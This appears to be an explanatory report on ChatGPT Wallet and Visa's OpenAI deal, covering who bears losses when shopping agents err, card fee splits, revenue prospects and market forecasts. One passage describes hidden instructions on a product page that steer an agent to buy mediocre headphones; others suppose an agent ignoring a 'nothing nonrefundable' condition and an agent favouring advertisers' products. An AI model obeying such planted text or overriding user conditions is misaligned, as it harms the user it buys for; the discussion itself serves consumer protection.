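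After that, the user could turn to American Express, if its protection applies, or to OpenAI, whose terms are restrictive. A date is easy to verify, so this looks like the kind of error American Express means to cover.

The user would still need a record of the chat, because the date of the wedding would appear only there. A record with only the limits OpenAI has described for delegation would show that the agent did nothing wrong, since it bought a flight for $560, under the $600 limit, and within the permitted period.

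Wagman proposes a fuller record that includes the user's priorities and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." With this record, the user could prove that the agent disobeyed. It would also protect OpenAI and American Express from people who change their travel plans and then blame the agent. But it wouldn't make the airline responsible, so it would help much more with a claim against OpenAI or American Express than with a chargeback.

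### A deceptive site got the agent to pay

Users are in the strongest position when a fake shop takes the money and sends nothing. Failure to deliver is a billing error, whether the user or the agent picked the shop. The user can withhold the $144 while the issuer pursues a chargeback. If the shop has emptied its account and disappeared, the merchant's bank bears the loss. The approval record hardly matters, because the user agreed to buy headphones and never received them.

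The user also has a good case if the shop sends a worthless pair that doesn't match the description. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* forbid merchants that use ChatGPT's shopping features from misrepresenting products or hiding fees. OpenAI could remove a merchant that breaks these policies, but that wouldn't refund the customer, and a dot can also buy from shops that never joined any OpenAI program.

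Hidden instructions make the dispute much harder. Suppose a page accurately describes a mediocre pair of headphones, but text visible only to software instructs the agent to choose them over better ones. The headphones arrive and match the description. The user's best argument may be the Regulation Z commentary, which counts a transaction as unauthorized if someone initiated it "through fraud or robbery." The seller would reply that the agent initiated the purchase and the user approved the product and the price.

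The seller's reply is strong while users approve every cart. It would be weaker if users let the agent buy without their approval, because no person would have seen the headphones before the agent paid. Even then, a court would have to decide whether tricking an agent counts as defrauding the cardholder, and whether a cardholder who now owns the headphones has received a benefit.

The approval record would be little use as evidence of the trick because it contains what the user saw, not what the agent read. Proving the trick would require a copy of the page as it was when the agent visited. OpenAI could keep such copies for use in disputes, since a dishonest seller will probably delete the text after the first complaint.

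### The EU and the UK

The wallet isn't available in the EU or the UK, where the law regulates how customers confirm electronic payments. For most online card payments, customers must pass a check using two of three things: something they know, something they have and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The check must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. Approving each cart fits these rules well, but delegation doesn't, because the user sets the limits before anyone knows the shop or the final price. Exemptions, such as those for small payments and trusted payees, would cover only some of an agent's orders. If a bank skips a required check, the customer generally doesn't pay for an unauthorized transaction. These rules give little protection to someone who properly confirmed a payment for the wrong thing.

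### Deciding in advance who pays

Wagman wants the industry to decide in advance who bears these losses, perhaps based on who could have prevented each one most cheaply. Card networks set a precedent when they introduced chip cards and made whichever party hadn't adopted the technology pay for certain counterfeit fraud. This gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade.

Under this test, OpenAI would often bear the loss, because its software can compare a ticket with the user's request before paying, while the airline and the issuer never see the request. But if the request is vague, such as "a weekend in June," the user could prevent the mistake most easily by naming the date. If the shop is fake, the loss might fall on the merchant's bank, which should have checked the business before giving it an account.

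If OpenAI or an issuer covered every mistake, users would have less reason to check their carts, and some would make false claims. American Express's terms reduce both problems by requiring a return first and a verifiable request.

The cost of covering agents' mistakes could be manageable for small purchases. If agents get 1% of $100 orders wrong and customers can't return half of those, covering the losses would cost an average of 50 cents per order. An issuer that collects about $2 in interchange on each order might be able to afford that. OpenAI currently takes no cut, so it would have to pay from its other revenue. Nonrefundable flights would cost much more to cover.

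Wagman doubts that private standards will settle the question, because every company writing them would prefer that someone else bear the loss. American Express is a partial exception. It has offered to cover some losses to make its cardholders more comfortable with agents, though it has reserved the right to change the terms at any time.

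## Who stands to make money from the deal?

Visa and OpenAI did not disclose in June how they would share any income from the deal, or whether either would pay the other. The only detail to emerge with the November launch was that OpenAI is taking no cut of wallet purchases for now, as Constantin noted, citing CNBC. The usual card fees still apply, so the issuer, the card network and the payment processor earn money from every purchase, while OpenAI pays to run the agent.

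### Where the fees on a $150 purchase go

US merchants paid $198.25 billion in processing fees in 2025, an average of 1.59% of what customers spent on their cards, according to the Nilson Report, a trade publication about card payments. At that average rate, a shop that sells a pair of headphones for $150 would pay $2.39 in fees.

This average is too low for ChatGPT Wallet because it includes debit cards, which cost merchants less and which the wallet doesn't accept. CardRates reports an average of 2.36% for Visa and Mastercard credit cards, or $3.54 on the headphones. The figure comes from the Merchants Payments Coalition, which campaigns for lower fees, but it is within the 2% to 3% range given by Shopify, which sells payment processing.

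The table applies the 2.36% rate to all three arrangements. The split of the $3.54 is an estimate based on the Congressional Research Service's figures, in which the issuer gets roughly two-thirds of the fee and Visa gets 10 to 20 cents per $100.

| Who gets the money | Ordinary credit card payment | Instant Checkout | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Issuer** | About $2.40 | About $2.40 | About $2.40 |
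| **Card network** | $0.15 to $0.30 | $0.15 to $0.30 | $0.15 to $0.30 |
| **Processor and merchant's bank** | About $0.90 | About $0.90 | About $0.90 |
| **OpenAI** | Nothing | $6.00 | Nothing for now |
| **Merchant** | $146.46 | $140.46 | $146.46 |

Instant Checkout's 4% fee brought the shop's total cost to $9.54. If the shop would otherwise have made $25 on the headphones, OpenAI took almost a quarter of that. OpenAI collected at least 20 times as much from the sale as the card network did.

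With the wallet, the shop again pays the ordinary cost of a credit card payment, including for customers who would otherwise have used debit cards. On a $150 order, that is about $1.15 more than the average across all cards. The difference is probably smaller for online shops if their customers already use credit cards more often than average.

On an American Express purchase, American Express keeps the shares that would otherwise go to a separate issuer, network and merchant's bank. It is unclear whether any of the three networks charges extra for the tokens it supplies to agents.

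### What Visa stands to gain

Visa's revenue rose 15% to nearly $46 billion in the financial year that ended in September, Hobart-Williams reports. That is about 16 cents for each of its 281 billion transactions, though the revenue includes money from other services.

Most wallet purchases probably won't add to Visa's revenue. If a customer who would have typed a Visa card number into a shop's website lets a dot use the same card instead, Visa collects the same fee. It gains only if agents lead people to buy more, shift purchases to cards from other payment methods, or create demand for Visa's other services.

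In Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Ryan McInerney told investors that agentic commerce would "expand our addressable market," meaning the payments that Visa could compete for. Three months later, he told them that agentic commerce would stay very small through 2027.

In the meantime, Visa has existing business to protect. People tend to pay with whatever card they have saved, and few would look up their bank details to save a dollar or two, but an agent could do so in seconds. Suppose the shop offers $2 off the headphones to anyone who pays by bank transfer, and the transfer costs the shop 50 cents. The shop still saves about $1 compared with a card payment, and an agent that looks only for the lowest price would choose the transfer. A shop could make the same offer for payment in stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar.

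*Why Visa's Agentic Commerce Play Isn't the Threat* (Thoelcke, 2026) describes the fear that shopping agents could reroute every transaction on Visa's network. Thoelcke thinks the fear is overdone and notes that investors have kept bidding up Visa's shares.

The share price is a poor guide to the OpenAI deal, however, because it reflects Visa's whole business and other factors too. In October, the shares slipped after Visa reported better results than analysts expected, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Visa Reports Higher 4Q Profit on Payment Volumes, Transactions Growth* (2026). It is unclear how much the June announcement moved them, if at all.

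Cards have advantages that an agent that compares only prices would miss. A credit card gives the customer rewards, several weeks to pay and a way to dispute an order that never arrives. Bank transfers and stablecoin payments are usually harder to reverse. Many users would want an agent to consider these advantages, especially when buying from an unfamiliar shop.

For now, ChatGPT Wallet accepts only credit cards, which may be the deal's main value to Visa. If people get used to agents that pay by card, companies offering cheaper payment methods will have to persuade them to switch.

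Visa is also preparing for stablecoins to catch on. On the day of the OpenAI announcement, Visa (2026) announced new ways for its clients to settle payments in stablecoins. By late July, it had launched a platform for issuing and moving them. McInerney said on the July call that stablecoins had yet to spread beyond a few uses and that Visa's role was "not to pick winners" among them.

Even if Visa carries stablecoin payments, it might earn less from them than from card payments. Its chief financial officer, Christopher Suh, said on the same call that Visa Direct, a service for sending money, typically has a lower yield than card payments. Visa Direct isn't a stablecoin service, but it shows that Visa's yield varies by type of payment.

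Visa could also make money by helping others deal with agents. Its "value-added services", which include fraud prevention and marketing, brought in almost a third of its revenue in the quarter to June and grew 34% after adjusting for exchange rates. McInerney listed Visa's new directory of agents and its tool for scoring merchants' websites among the products for sellers. If agents make fraud harder to recognize, merchants will need more of this help, even if their total sales stay the same. It is unclear what Visa charges for either tool.

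### How OpenAI could earn money from shopping

OpenAI could bring back a fee, since it has ruled one out only for now. Merchants resented paying 4%, but OpenAI could charge less or charge someone else. Apple, for example, has reportedly charged US card issuers about 0.15% of credit card purchases made with Apple Pay. A similar fee on the headphones would bring OpenAI less than 25 cents, compared with the $6 it used to collect, and would come out of the issuer's $2.40 instead of the shop's profit.

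Subscriptions may earn OpenAI more than transaction fees at first. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year. To earn the same amount from fees, OpenAI would need that subscriber to spend $6,000 a year through the wallet at a 4% fee, or $160,000 at 0.15%.

OpenAI therefore has a reason to keep the wallet on its paid plans for a while, besides wanting to test it on a small group. If dots and the wallet persuaded one in a thousand of ChatGPT's roughly 1.1 billion nonpaying weekly users to pay $20 a month, OpenAI would take in about $264 million more a year. But the wallet adds only the checkout, so it may not persuade many people by itself.

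Advertising could bring in much more than either, but it would create a conflict of interest. Retailers currently struggle to connect AI shopping with sales, and purchase records could show a headphone maker that its ad in ChatGPT led to a sale. But if brands pay OpenAI, the company has a reason to build an agent that favors their products over the ones that suit the user best. People might then trust the agent less and buy less through it. It is unclear whether OpenAI plans to use the wallet's records for advertising, though one executive, Chaya Nayak, leads its product work on both payments and making money from ChatGPT.

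OpenAI might also make money from a credit card. In its June article, Visa (2026) wrote that future uses of the partnership might include "premium consumer and small business credit product experiences." If this led to a ChatGPT credit card, the issuer might pay OpenAI for new customers or share income from their spending, as banks do with airlines. Visa gave no details, so it may have meant something more modest.

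OpenAI may also benefit from the deal when it goes public. Two days before the Visa announcement, it said it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public (Schisgall, 2026, *Visa to Secure Payments for Shoppers on ChatGPT in OpenAI Partnership*). The timing may be a coincidence, but a wallet that earns no fees can help sell shares if it convinces investors that OpenAI will eventually earn money from its users' shopping. Investors who remember Instant Checkout may want to see some purchases before they are convinced.

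### New sales and new costs for merchants and issuers

A merchant gains from an agent's order if it would not have made the sale otherwise. Suppose again that a shop makes $25 on the headphones and another $10 from advertising and extra items when a person visits its website. The shop gains $25 when an agent brings a new customer, and loses $10 when an existing customer orders through an agent instead of visiting the website. With these invented figures, the shop comes out ahead if more than two in seven agent orders are sales it would not have made otherwise. A little-known shop can reach that share more easily than a large chain.

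Merchants and payment processors also have to prepare for agents' purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Earnings* (2026). A shop that pays a consultant $5,000 for this would need 200 new headphone sales to recover the money.

The wallet won't address merchants' long-standing complaint about card fees. In Inside Outdoor's *‘Swipe’ Fees Reach Record $198.25 Billion*, the Merchants Payments Coalition calls these fees, which rose 5.9% in 2025, most merchants' highest operating cost after labor. Merchants had hoped new technology would give them cheaper ways to take payment, but OpenAI chose the most expensive common type of card.

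Issuers stand to make more from each purchase than Visa does. The issuer collects roughly $2.40 in interchange on the headphones, but spends some of it on the customer's rewards. Banks were already collecting more in card fees before the wallet existed, judging by the title of the St. Louis Fed's *Credit and Debit Card Fees Collected by Banks Rose in 2025*.

Banks compete to issue the card that a user adds to the wallet. Many users will probably add one card and rarely change it. Once OpenAI launches delegation, the bank that issued that card could collect interchange for years on repeat orders, such as diapers, without the user choosing the card again.

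Issuers could also face new costs. If an agent orders the wrong headphones and the customer complains, one of the issuer's employees may have to spend half an hour investigating. At $30 an hour, that would cost the issuer $15, about what it earns in interchange on six purchases, even if it refused the refund.

### Rival networks and shopping agents

Visa shares the wallet in ChatGPT with Mastercard and American Express. Mastercard has its own program for agents, called Agent Pay, and American Express has Agentic Commerce Experiences. The user picks the card, so Visa's share of the purchases will depend largely on how many users prefer a Visa card.

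Visa had a strong reason to join even without an advantage over the other two. If it had stayed out, a user with both a Visa card and a Mastercard could have put only the Mastercard in the wallet. Visa would then have lost purchases it handles today.

Visa also works with other AI companies. In October, it had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). Hobart-Williams lists Anthropic and Microsoft alongside OpenAI. Visa is also working with Meta on payments across Facebook and Instagram, as McInerney told investors in July. The number of partners measures Visa's reach, but those partners could still bring in very few purchases.

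Competition between shopping agents is a bigger threat to OpenAI than to Visa. Google has a shopping feature called Universal Cart, and Amazon is selling its own shopping AI, as The Next Web reported in June. Amazon also owns its store, has its customers' cards on file, and blocks OpenAI's agents from buying there. If someone buys headphones through Amazon's agent instead of ChatGPT, OpenAI can't earn a fee, but Visa still gets its 15 to 30 cents if the customer pays with a Visa card.

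Stripe, which works with both OpenAI and Visa, is also well placed to profit. It earns money when it processes a payment for a shop, so it doesn't depend on any particular agent or card network succeeding.

Visa's bigger risk is that one AI company becomes so popular with shoppers that it can demand better terms. If a fifth of online orders came through ChatGPT, OpenAI could ask Visa or its issuers for a share of the card fees and threaten to make another payment method the default. Visa would have more bargaining power if shoppers were spread among many agents, which is a good reason for it to sign up so many partners.

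### Purchases by businesses

Business payments may give Visa more new income than shopping does. Companies pay many of their bills by bank transfer or check. If an agent pays one of those bills with a Visa card, Visa earns a fee it would not have earned otherwise.

In October, Visa said that automatic invoice payments would be among the first uses of AI to catch on commercially, Hobart-Williams reported. After adjusting for exchange rates, Visa's revenue from commercial payments and money transfers grew by 17% in the quarter to June, compared with 13% for the whole company. Agents can't have contributed much to this growth, because they still make so few payments.

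Fees are an obstacle here too. With a 2.36% fee, a supplier would pay $472 to accept a card for a $20,000 invoice. Business cards have their own rates, so the actual cost could be higher or lower, but a bank transfer would usually cost far less. The supplier might accept a card to be paid sooner, but otherwise gains little from an agent that makes the customer's paperwork easier.

Codex would instead buy computing power and access to other companies' software, Axios reported. Suppose Codex is testing a company's new website overnight and uses up the computing time the company has paid for. If the company had set a $100 spending limit, Codex could buy another $40 worth and finish by morning. OpenAI might benefit twice, because it also sells this kind of computing.

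Some of these purchases would be too small to make by card. An agent might need a piece of data that costs 5 cents, but card payments usually carry a fixed fee as well as a percentage, and the fixed fee alone could exceed the price. The agent could instead buy $20 of credit in advance, as people do with prepaid phones. Companies might also use stablecoins for tiny payments if that turned out to be cheaper.

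Little of this works through OpenAI yet, because the wallet is still limited to dots. The card networks' own services for paying invoices are further along, ranging from pilots to generally available products, PYMNTS reported in November. Companies can use those services without ChatGPT Wallet, so their growth would be weak evidence of whether Visa's deal with OpenAI is succeeding.

### What the forecasts count

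Forecasts of AI shopping range from billions of dollars to trillions, partly because they count different things. The table includes Salesforce's estimate for the 2025 holidays to show how much the total depends on how AI shopping is defined.

| | What it counts | Where | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EMARKETER** | Online sales through AI platforms | US | More than $20 billion in 2026, rising to $144 billion within three years |
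| **Highest estimates cited by Hobart-Williams** | The agentic commerce market, which analysts define in different ways | Worldwide | Up to $5 trillion by 2030 |
| **Salesforce** | Sales that AI or agents influenced, including through a shop's own recommendations | Worldwide | $262 billion in the 2025 holiday season |

The first two estimates are hard to compare, if only because EMARKETER's covers one country and ends around 2029, while the $5 trillion one is for the whole world in 2030.

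The definitions make a bigger difference. Suppose a customer asks ChatGPT for headphones, clicks a link and pays on the shop's website. EMARKETER may include the sale in its total, since it describes sales through AI platforms as the "first step" toward true agentic commerce. Salesforce would probably count it as a sale that AI influenced. A strict count of purchases by agents would exclude it because the customer paid.

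Salesforce's estimate for one holiday season is larger than EMARKETER's forecast for a full year around 2029 because Salesforce uses a broad definition. It counts far more purchases, many of which would have happened without AI.

EMARKETER's forecast is still ambitious, because sales would have to nearly double every year for three years. The $5 trillion figure is harder to assess. Hobart-Williams notes that some analysts expect a tiny fraction of that.

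Most of this money goes to the shops, not to Visa or OpenAI. If all $144 billion of EMARKETER's forecast went through Visa cards, Visa would collect roughly $144 million to $288 million, at 10 to 20 cents per $100. That is less than 1% of its current revenue, and much of it would replace fees that Visa already earns. OpenAI would collect almost $5.8 billion if all those sales went through ChatGPT and merchants agreed to pay 4%. Merchants have already refused to pay that once.

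If purchases by AI agents reached $5 trillion a year, Visa's fees on them would be $5 billion to $10 billion. That would be a large addition to its $46 billion in revenue, but only if every purchase used a Visa card and none replaced a payment Visa would have handled anyway.
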